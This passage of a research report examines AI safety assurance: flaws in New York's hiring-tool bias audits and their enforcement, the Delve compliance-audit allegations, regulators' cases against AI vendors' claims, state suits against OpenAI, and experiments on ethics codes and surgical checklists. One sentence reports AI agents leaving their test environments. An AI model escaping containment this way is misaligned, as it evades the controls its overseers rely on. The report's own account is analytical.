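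An auditor could narrow the range further by looking at how the software treated the unknown applicants, which its records should show. Suppose it selected 25 of the 50. The worst case for the group is now that it contains the 25 people the software rejected and none of those it selected. The three sets of assumptions give these ranges for a reported ratio of 0.90:

| What the auditor assumes or knows about the 50 applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
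|---|---|---|
| All may belong to the group, results unknown | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| A fifth belong to the group, results unknown | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Any number may belong to the group, and the software selected 25 | 0.72 | 1.12 |

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that laws require auditors to report results for applicants whose demographic group is unknown. This would take little extra work, since auditors wouldn't have to ask anyone for their race. Assuming that people who decline to state their race resemble those who state it is not an adequate substitute, because the researchers concluded from other studies that the two groups are unlikely to match.

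### Averages across employers

Local Law 144 lets an auditor combine data from many employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore post an audit that contains very little of its own data, and readers usually can't tell how much of the data is the employer's. In several cases, different employers' reports on the same vendor's tools appeared to contain identical results. Pooling does help small employers, who may have too few applicants for a meaningful test.

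Employers use the same tool for different jobs, and an average across those jobs can hide disparities within each. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 30 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for finance jobs. Overall, it selects 90 of 200 applicants from each group, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white selection rate is 1. For the finance jobs alone, that ratio is 0.75.

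*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study led by Stanford researchers, examined 4 million applications for about 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor. In the combined data, every racial group's impact ratio was above 0.8. When each position was analyzed separately, about one in ten showed adverse impact against Black applicants and about one in twenty against Asian applicants, according to eWeek's *Stanford Study*. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), in the trade magazine Human Resources Director, reports that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to a position where the tool had an adverse impact on their group.

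This is strong evidence against relying on pooled ratios. The study counted a position only if the gap was both large and statistically significant, which excludes many gaps that arise by chance in small samples. But its data come from employers in many places and cover December 2018 to December 2022, before the city began to enforce the law, so it can't show whether the law has made the tools fairer. The researchers don't yet know why the tools were biased, according to Stanford University (2026).

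### How the city has enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mainly handles matters such as misleading sales practices and workers' pay and leave. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) describes an "education-first approach" and says the department had not received a significant number of complaints.

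A lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers are obeying this law. To complain, applicants must suspect that software rejected them, know that the law exists, guess that it covers the employer and reach the right office. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. Staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline for the audit, and 75% of the calls about hiring software never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

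The Comptroller also repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. The department had identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and the data they used. The department hadn't used its workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

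The 17 were potential violations, and the department may have had reasons to dismiss some of them, but the difference is too large to be explained by differences in judgment alone. Both reviews also likely understate the problem. They covered only companies that researchers and advocates had already found to have published an audit, so they couldn't show how many companies should have published one and didn't.

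In reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list its promises, including clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and more help from the technology office. The department declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the 17 violations the Comptroller had found. Those refusals matter more than most of the promises, because a system that relies on complaints will miss violations that applicants can't see. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and gains from stricter enforcement.

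Wright and colleagues wrote that the department had no power under the law to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that it had this power but rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city doesn't need a new law to start looking for violations.

Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, took over the department in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given it more money and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The department can now do much more to enforce Local Law 144, but it also has many other rules to enforce, and its early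 priorities have included subscriptions and pricing as well as algorithmic decisions.

Federal enforcement, which the city had partly relied on, has moved in the opposite direction. Discrimination law can apply to a hiring test that disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it to, unless the test measures something the job requires. Burrows (2026), who once chaired the federal commission that enforces this protection, complains in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking it. If employers fear federal investigators less, they may have less reason to hide a bad audit, but a published one is also less likely to have consequences.

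### What the law has achieved

Most of the evidence against the audits, including the random numbers and missing applicants, exists because the law required employers to publish results. Before July 2023, outsiders could rarely see how a commercial hiring tool treated different groups. Now anyone can download a table of imperfect results from 116 audits, nearly all of which name the auditor.

The law has also created customers for a new auditing profession. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 audit firms, and some of their staff have argued publicly for better methods. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who had carried out such audits, sets out criteria for auditing under the law and warns that mathematical tests alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino welcome the law as a step towards standard independent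 audits. They suggest that regulators re-examine a small random sample of audited systems in depth, so that clients who supply false data risk being caught. Auditors who can propose such checks could help the next city that passes a similar law.

Auditing firms have also turned the legal minimum into a cheap product. Eticas describes its compliance software as a "lite" version of its main auditing platform, at a fraction of the cost of a manual audit. Lower prices could bring in employers who would otherwise ignore the law. They also make it easier for employers to buy only the required ratios, which is enough to meet their legal duty. Whether auditors report honestly when their clients pay them is a separate problem, and there is better evidence on it from other industries.

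Wright and colleagues criticise the law, but they think it may do most of its good inside companies, by making employers measure what their software does and discuss whether they need it. One employer told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere. That is a change in behaviour, but the evidence for it is one firm's account.

### Why nobody knows whether discrimination has fallen

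An employer that stops using hiring software doesn't necessarily become fairer. If the software selected women at 0.8 times the rate of men, and the recruiters who replace it select them at 0.7 times the rate, women are worse off. The law doesn't require employers to publish these figures for human recruiters, so applicants and researchers can't make the comparison.

Comparing the published ratios from year to year shows little about whether the tools improved. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023 but could match only 13 with a report for 2024. Some of the second reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the first, while others added newer data to old. Few gave enough detail to show whether the vendor had changed the software in between. Some employers had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so the earlier figures survived only if someone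 had saved a copy. If the average ratio rose from one year to the next, the tools might have improved, the auditors might have chosen different data, or employers with bad results might have stopped publishing.

Comparing New York with another city would be more informative, but researchers would need to know which employers in each city use the software, and neither city keeps a list. They would also need to follow applicants through to job offers, since a tool's ratio covers only the hiring step where the tool is used.

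Two of the gaps could be closed for future audits. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep every audit on a public website. If the duty also depended on what the software does, as Wright and colleagues suggest, rather than on how much weight employers say they give its score, researchers would have a total to measure compliance against. They still couldn't recover data from before July 2023, because nobody was collecting the ratios then. A city considering a similar law could require a year of confidential reporting before audits become public, to provide a baseline for comparison.

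## Enforcement cases and exposed failures

Outsiders could find fault with New York's bias audits because the law made employers publish them. Most certificates and safety claims give outsiders much less to inspect, so it usually takes a leak, an investigator or a lawsuit to expose a false one. These cases provide the most detailed accounts of how firms produce false assurances and who believes them, but many settle without a judge deciding what happened.

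### Delve and the ready-made audit

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, promised to use AI to get companies through compliance audits quickly. Its main product was the SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on data security that many buyers expect from vendors. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused the firm of supplying fake evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer claims to work for a former customer and to have investigated with people at other customers.

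In a normal SOC 2 audit, the company describes its systems and lists its controls. An accountant then decides how to test each control, examines the evidence, and reports the results and an overall opinion. For a Type II report, the accountant also checks whether the controls worked over a period, such as three months. The accountant must be independent of whoever set up the controls, so that nobody audits their own work.

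According to deepdelver, Delve's customers could get through most of this by clicking "accept". The platform supplied finished policies, a list of ten standard risks and minutes of board meetings that had never taken place. Customers could publish a "trust page" of security measures before they had done any work. The page for deepdelver's employer listed a penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system, and data recovery drills, though the company had done neither. Delve first asked \$15,000 for the SOC 2 package. When the customer mentioned a competitor, Delve lowered the price to \$6,000 and added a second certificate and a 200-hour penetration test.

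The accuser also admits to misconduct. Their company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken too long. When buyers sent security questionnaires, Delve's AI answered about 70% of the questions from those policies, so the answers listed tests that nobody had carried out. The company kept quiet in the hope of winning the contracts. This admission makes the account more believable, because people rarely invent such things about themselves, though an anonymous author risks less by confessing.

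#### The leaked reports

The leaked documents are better evidence than one customer's story. In December 2025 an unknown sender told hundreds of customers that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their reports had been open to the public. deepdelver analysed 575 leaked files. Of these, 81 were forms for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and 494 were SOC 2 reports, including 259 of Type II. Much of the text was the same from one company to the next:

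| Text | Reports containing it |
|---|---|
| A sentence about software that scans devices | 493 of 494 |
| A sentence with a particular grammatical mistake | 492 of 494 |
| A test result: no security incidents had occurred (with the same word missing) | 259 of 259 Type II |
| A test result: no significant changes to staff or their roles | 259 of 259 Type II |
| A test result: no customers had left | 259 of 259 Type II |

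These counts don't mean that the reports were 99.8% identical. Sacra's investor research piece *\$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* refers to 493 "nearly-identical" reports, but 493 is the number that contained one particular sentence. Shared wording can also be innocent, since many companies choose their controls from the same standard list.

The last three rows are harder to explain because they are test results rather than descriptions. Each result means the auditor couldn't test a control because the event that would have triggered it never happened. If 95% of companies go through an audit period without a significant change of staff or roles, and the companies are independent of one another, the chance that all 259 did so is 0.95²⁵⁹, or about 1 in 600,000. Young start-ups probably change more often, which would make the coincidence even less likely. Some reports also contained an auditor's opinion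 before the customer had supplied a description of its business.

But these were drafts, so an auditor could have deleted the ready-made results, tested the controls and written up the actual results. deepdelver says the auditors simply signed the drafts. To check this claim, someone would have to compare the drafts with the signed reports and with the auditors' working papers, which should record any tests they did.

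#### Delve's reply and where the case stands

Delve denied the accusation within days. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors issue the reports, that customers may choose their own auditor, and that the board minutes were templates for customers to edit. But it also describes Delve giving customers a draft report and the auditors "next" testing the controls. Both sides therefore agree that a draft came before the tests, but disagree about whether the auditors then did any real testing. Delve did not explain why drafts would already contain results.

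On an older sales page, *AI agents that run compliance for you*, Delve had advertised that "Delve does your audit for you". This may have been loose marketing language for handling the paperwork, but it is the opposite of what the firm said after the accusation.

The chief executive, Karun Kaushik, conceded a little more in early April. He wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the firm had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said Delve would offer free re-audits, drop auditors that didn't meet its standards and halt all automation that touched audits. He admitted poor standards but not fraud. Kaushik also blamed the affair on an attacker who had bought Delve's service under false pretences and taken its data. In December he had told customers that human error made the spreadsheet public. Both explanations could be true, if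 the attacker found a file that Delve had left open, but neither bears on whether the reports were genuine.

The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the start-up programme Y Combinator had removed Delve. One of Delve's founders described this as "parting ways". As of April 2026, no court had found Delve liable.

Delve was by then a defendant in a lawsuit over a data breach. In March, criminals had stolen the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, a widely used software library, and released versions containing malicious code. The malicious versions reached Mercor, a company that recruits people to produce training data for AI developers. LiteLLM's maker had obtained its security certifications through Delve. According to the compliance blog compliancehub.wiki, two plaintiffs sued all three companies in a federal court in Texas, alleging among other things that the certifications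 rested on fabricated evidence. Even if the plaintiffs prove this, they may struggle to show that it caused their loss, because Mercor was not Delve's customer and a company that passes an honest audit can still have its credentials stolen.

#### Who relied on the certificates

If deepdelver is right, the false assurance spread beyond Delve's customers. They showed the reports to their own buyers, who were less likely to know how the reports were made. According to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, at least one listed company also reportedly cited a Delve-based audit to investors in its Securities and Exchange Commission filings. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on bad certificates may also be held responsible for them.

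deepdelver's employer found that quite a few large companies never looked at its report and simply ticked a box. Other buyers asked to see the penetration test itself or the latest risk assessment, and the employer lost several contracts because it had nothing honest to send. A buyer can ask for these documents in one email, and that request is much harder to satisfy with a template than a request for the certificate is.

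#### The same package for AI

Delve was selling AI governance in the same way, but the leak is no evidence about AI certificates because all 575 files concerned data security. On its sales page *ISO 42001*, Delve promised the AI management-system certificate "in days, not months", although the page's own timetable added up to two to five weeks. On another page, it told customers that the certificate would add credibility and help them demonstrate fairness and accountability. Delve also offered help with NIST's AI framework in a product listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

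Compliance firms can easily reuse the model because ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 have the same basic structure. Both require policies, a risk assessment, internal audits and a management review, so a firm with templates, evidence storage and friendly auditors for one standard needs only new text for the other. Sacra expects AI governance to be the next big market for Vanta, Delve's larger competitor. Vanta also stands to gain from customers who need to redo their certificates.

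Ready-made evidence is a bigger risk with AI than with data security. An auditor can check disk encryption by inspecting a laptop but has no equally quick way to check whether an AI system treats patients fairly, so a template risk assessment could go unchallenged for years. Low prices and fast results may also attract the firms with the most to hide, a possibility researchers have studied in other kinds of certificates.

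### Claims that regulators tested

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand internal documents that buyers would not see. It treats a claim as deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably and could affect their decisions, and it does not have to prove intent. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes it. Missing proof is therefore more serious in law than in the working test for safety-washing. An unsupported claim might be true, but anyone who states a fact in an advertisement implies that they have grounds for it.

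#### accessiBe

The company accessiBe sold accessWidget, a compliance plug-in that it said used AI to make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the international guidelines for making sites usable by people with disabilities. In January 2025, the FTC alleged that the plug-in failed to do this for basic elements such as menus, headings, tables and images. The FTC also accused accessiBe of presenting reviews as independent without disclosing its links to the reviewers.

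The company agreed to pay \$1 million, without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order, of April 2025, bars it from claiming that its automated products can make any website compliant unless it has evidence. A plug-in that repairs some faults can still help a blind visitor, and the order doesn't rule otherwise. The allegations against accessiBe concerned its claim that the plug-in repaired enough faults to make the whole site compliant. Site owners who believed this had less reason to hire someone to fix the rest. The remaining faults would then affect disabled visitors, who hadn't bought the product and had probably never seen the advertisement.

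#### IntelliVision

IntelliVision advertised its face recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias". In a complaint announced in December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this claim. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and variants generated from those images, not on millions of faces as it claimed. In NIST tests, error rates for the company's algorithms differed by sex and region of birth.

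The order became final in January 2025. It forbids IntelliVision from misrepresenting the software's accuracy or its performance across groups, and requires the company to support any such claim with competent testing. IntelliVision paid no money and, like accessiBe, did not admit wrongdoing.

The word "bias" in the advertisement has several reasonable meanings. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who soon afterwards became the FTC's chairman, wrote separately that the complaint did not settle which one is correct. Because IntelliVision hadn't defined the word, he thought the company had to be able to support its claim under every reasonable meaning. This rule is also sensible for words like "safe" and "responsible", since a vendor that wants to promise less can say exactly what it tested.

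IntelliVision could comply with the order by deleting a sentence from its website and continuing to sell the same software. The order protects buyers from a false statement and may give the company a reason to run better tests, but it helps the people the software misidentifies only if buyers or engineers then act differently.

#### Evolv

In November 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv Technologies had exaggerated what its AI-assisted scanners could do. Evolv had sold them to schools as a way to detect weapons without stopping pupils for harmless belongings. The FTC cited a school where a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a pupil then used to stab another. The settlement allowed some schools to cancel their contracts, but this did not help the injured pupil.

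The stabbing doesn't prove that the advertising caused the injury. If the school had known the truth, it might have bought a metal detector, or it might have bought nothing. It is much easier to establish that a scanner missed a knife than to establish what the buyer would otherwise have done.

#### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that used generative AI to summarise patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals gave the company patient data in real time. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which implied that its summaries almost never contained seriously harmful fabrications.

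The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces in September 2024. His office had concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, the company must either explain what any such figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor check it. Pieces must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

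Supporting a rate that low takes a lot of work. If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, they would need to check some 300,000 summaries without finding any severe errors. At three minutes each, this would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one doctor. A company might automate part of the checking, but then it would need to know how often the automatic checker misses an error.

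A company can also lower the rate by how it defines "severe". Suppose reviewers find 40 invented details in 100,000 summaries, and 10 of them could lead to the wrong treatment. If the company counts an error as severe only when a doctor would have failed to notice it, the number might fall from 10 to zero without any change to the software. A hospital that knew the definition could object to it, so the Texas requirement to disclose definitions may help patients more than a fine would have.

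### The suits over ChatGPT

The companies in these cases were small or medium-sized. In 2026 American states began to sue a leading AI developer on similar grounds, starting with Florida, which sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses them of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. According to EPIC, an American privacy group, Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, among other orders.

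Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the states accuse the company of harming children as well as deceiving adults. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people towards suicide. Mark Neely's point that such a case does not depend on whether the model is dangerous applies only to the deception claims, for which the states need to show that OpenAI made a misleading claim. To prove that ChatGPT injured people, they need evidence about particular conversations and what would have happened without them, which is much harder to get.

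In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI responds that it has built protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect". That caveat could be a good defence against the charge of deception if OpenAI told its users this clearly enough. It is a weaker defence against the charge of injury, because a warning doesn't make a product less harmful to a child who never read it.

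Besides corrected advertisements, the states suing OpenAI want changes to how ChatGPT works, penalties and damages. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values. A court that granted this would need a way to judge whether OpenAI had demonstrated alignment, and researchers have not agreed on one.

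These are all still allegations, and a court may never decide them. In August, Meta agreed to an \$18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety on its social networks, which ended a trial. If OpenAI also settles, the public may get stronger safeguards but no ruling on whether OpenAI's safety claims were false.

Regulators have also asked companies about safety without accusing them of false advertising. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, and the press reported a further FTC inquiry into AI companies in 2026. Such orders let the FTC compare a company's advertising with its internal tests.

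A coalition of fifteen states wrote to OpenAI after an AI security breach. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI's actions may have broken consumer-protection, privacy and other laws. The Iowa Attorney General's office, which led the coalition, says the states want OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the breach until it can show that it runs them responsibly. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents had left their test environments. The Commission can enforce the AI Act's safety duties directly, without having to find a customer who was misled.

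### How common false assurance is

These cases don't show how many offenders there are. An agency that brings five cases in a year may have caught all five offenders, or 1% of 500. The number of cases also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, set aside an order it had made a year earlier against Rytr, a maker of AI writing software, for reasons other than Rytr's conduct since the order.

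The Delve leak is unusually large, but its 494 SOC 2 reports cover at most 29% of the more than 1,700 customers Delve claimed by March 2026. The leak also can't show how other compliance firms work. Rivals have a commercial reason to say they work differently, and critics who assume all firms work the same way have no comparable documents from other firms.

Investigators also tend to find the falsehoods that are easiest to check. The FTC could compare accessiBe's claims with published guidelines and IntelliVision's with NIST's tests. Pieces had made a numerical claim about its safety. If a vendor's software ranked heart attacks too low without anyone noticing, and its brochure mentioned only "responsible triage", investigators would have much less to check. If, as critics expect, safety claims are furthest from the truth where harm is hard to see, the worst examples may be the least likely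 to lead to a case.

### Whether lawsuits make companies say less

Developers can reduce the risk of such suits by publishing less. American courts generally treat vague boasts, such as "we take safety seriously", as sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on, but a specific figure can lead to an investigation. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company like Pieces to remove its error rate and write about its commitment to patients instead.

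Something similar may have happened with environmental claims. In 2022 South Pole, a company that sells climate advice and carbon credits, surveyed more than 1,200 companies and found that nearly a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them beyond the minimum, a practice known as "greenhushing". Fear of being accused of greenwashing is one likely cause, but the survey can't separate it from others, such as customers who don't care or politicians who dislike climate targets. The effect of this kind of fear is also hard to measure among AI developers, who have been weakening their voluntary safety pledges for other reasons, including competition.

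When vendors withdraw claims about their products, how much the public loses depends on whether the claims were sound. A hospital is better off without an error rate that the vendor made up, but worse off if a careful vendor withdraws a sound figure because defending it in court would cost too much. The requirement to have evidence before making a claim helps distinguish these cases, since the careful vendor can produce its tests. However, a small firm may not want to pay lawyers to find out whether a judge finds those tests sufficient.

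The more serious danger is that lawsuits will discourage companies from looking for problems or recording them. Florida's suit relies partly on the claim that OpenAI ignored internal warnings. If written warnings become evidence against a company, its managers may prefer that staff raise concerns by telephone or not run the test. The junior engineer who wants the missing figures for women with heart attacks would then face another objection, that the figures might be used in court. Public admissions carry a similar risk. For example, a plaintiff could quote OpenAI's disclosure about monitoring GPT-6 Astra to show that the company knew of a danger before the release.

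A clear warning placed where customers will see it is one of the best defences against a charge of deception, because it is hard to argue that a company hid what it published. Suits over false reassurance therefore give companies some reason to be frank. A frank system card offers little protection if the company's advertising contradicts it. The cases so far have punished overstatement rather than candour, and the Texas settlement requires Pieces to disclose more than before.

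Lawmakers can reduce the temptation to stay silent by making some disclosure compulsory and protecting honest mistakes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption should protect a company that tested carefully and turned out to be wrong, but not one that never looked. Judges will have to decide what was reasonable, with little guidance where experts still disagree about how to measure the risk.

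## Experiments on codes, checklists and auditors

To find out whether a code, a checklist or a new kind of audit reduces harm, researchers have to introduce it in some places and not in others, ideally chosen at random, and compare the results. A lawsuit can't show whether a true safety assurance would have prevented harm, only that the one a company gave was false. Comparing firms with and without safety certificates, as researchers have done for workplace accidents, may only show that safer firms are more likely to seek certificates. Researchers have rarely run experiments on AI safety procedures. The best evidence comes from operating theatres and factories, and there is also one experiment on software developers.

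### Codes of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, intends its code of ethics to be a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects such decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. Each participant read 11 short scenarios, mostly based on questions that programmers had posted online, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one scenario, the developer could copy data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office.

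About half the participants, chosen at random, learned that the ACM code was central to the company's culture, saw a short version and could open the full text. The rest learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any scenario, among students or professionals. Five of the 49 professionals who saw the code would have taken the data home, compared with 6 of the 56 who didn't.

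This is weaker evidence against codes than it sounds. On a scenario that divided the professionals evenly, a sample of this size would reliably detect an effect only if the code moved answers by about 27 percentage points, and few documents have that much influence. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal. The experiment measured only what people said they would do, so it did not test whether codes give employees grounds for refusing an order, as some researchers claim. Several earlier experiments in other occupations found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others found no effect.

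One scenario in McNamara and colleagues' experiment resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen cars ran software that cut their emissions only when it detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write such software, but some of the other students had. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of infamous cases might influence them more than a code does. However, they didn't control which students knew the story, and students who follow such news may simply be more scrupulous. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* also used memorable stories to engage staff who thought responsible-AI tools had nothing to do with them.

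Newer studies of AI ethics tools have more often asked people what they think of a tool than measured what it changed. For *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025), nine practitioners rated how relatable and useful they found one such tool. Six somewhat agreed that AI ethics addresses questions that help their team make better decisions, and three were neutral. However, people can rate a tool favourably and still build the same products. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) reviews how researchers evaluate such tools and proposes steps towards testing whether the tools work.

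### The surgical checklist

Researchers have studied the World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist far more thoroughly than any safety checklist in AI. Introduced in 2008, it has 19 items that a surgical team confirms aloud at three points in an operation. Before the anaesthetic, the team checks the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone introduces themselves by name and role, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the count of needles and sponges is complete.

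*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients at eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, before the hospitals adopted a surgical checklist with 3,955 patients afterwards. Complications fell by more than a third and deaths by nearly half. Britain's health service began a nationwide checklist programme within weeks, and thousands of hospitals elsewhere adopted the checklist.

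Ontario's hospitals adopted surgical safety checklists between 2008 and 2010, as the province prepared to publish how often each hospital used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals during three months before adoption and three months after, and found no significant change in deaths or complications.

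Two randomised trials of the World Health Organization's surgical checklist appeared in 2015. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, one specialty at a time, in random order. Specialties still waiting for the checklist served as the comparison. This design, called a stepped wedge, suits a measure that people expect to do good, because every group eventually gets it. The other trial, in India, covered 700 patients and appears in a review by de Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*.

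| Study | Patients or operations | Complications without and with the list | Deaths without and with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | 7,688 | 11.0%, 7.0% | 1.5%, 0.8% |
| Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) | 215,711 | 3.86%, 3.82% (not significant) | 0.71%, 0.65% (not significant) |
| Norway (Haugen and colleagues) | 4,475 | 19.9%, 11.5% | 1.6%, 1.0% (not significant) |
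| India (trial reported by de Jager and colleagues) | 700 | 52%, 46% (not significant) | 10%, 5.7% |

The complication rates differ so much partly because the studies counted different things. About 60% of the Ontario patients, for example, had operations that didn't require a hospital stay. Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

*Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, a later nationwide study by Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, associated the checklist with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, which makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national patient safety programme, so the checklist may not account for the whole fall.

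### Why the surgical studies disagree

Defenders of the surgical checklist mostly attribute Ontario's result to hospitals using the list poorly. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010 onward. Lucian Leape, a patient safety specialist at Harvard, found such figures hard to believe, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. A Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory completed it fully in only 39% of operations. The risk of death there fell only for patients whose teams had completed the whole list, though staff may have been more likely to skip items for the sickest patients.

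*Surgical checklists* (O'Connor, Reddin and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey answered by 107 operating-theatre staff at an Irish hospital. Most thought that the checklist improved safety and should be compulsory. But when asked whether everyone in theatre stops and listens while a colleague goes through it, surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses all most often answered "strongly disagree". The hospital's form required three signatures, and teams often went through it just when the anaesthetist was busiest. O'Connor and colleagues warn that careless use could give staff a false sense of safety.

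Poor use of the checklist is a plausible explanation for the Ontario result, but those who defend the checklist this way have overstated their case. All but four of the 101 hospitals had run a special training or introduction programme. Leape also objected that three months is too short to see an effect, yet Haynes and colleagues found a large effect when they began collecting their "after" data in the first week of use. Other critics, writing for the Canadian health publisher Longwoods, said they were "troubled" by the Ontario study's methods and conclusions. Some of them had worked on introducing the checklist across Canada, so they had relevant experience but also an interest in defending it.

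Another possible explanation is that the checklist helps most where basic precautions are missing. In the eight-hospital study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the poorer sites, while the fall at the richer ones, from 0.9% to 0.6%, could have been chance. At one poorer hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. A reminder about antibiotics could plausibly do that, but it would help less at a hospital that already gives them on time. This can't be the full explanation, however, because complications fell by about 40% at the Norwegian hospitals, and Norway is a rich country.

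Sceptics point out that the early studies were weakly designed. The 2009 study compared each hospital with its own past and had no control group. Its researchers also told the hospitals where their care was deficient before introducing the list, and people often do better when they know someone is measuring their work. At one of the richer hospitals, 94% of patients received all six precautions the study tracked, both before and after the list was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork might explain the fall, but so might chance or the staff's knowledge that they were being measured.

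de Jager and colleagues found the same weakness across the 25 studies in their review, only four of which had a control group observed at the same time. One British study shows why this matters. Complications rose from 21.5% to 26.8% in the group that received the checklist and team training, while they fell slightly in the comparison group. Overall, complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that examined them, and deaths in 4 of 18. None of those four was in a developed country, though the review was completed before the Scottish study appeared.

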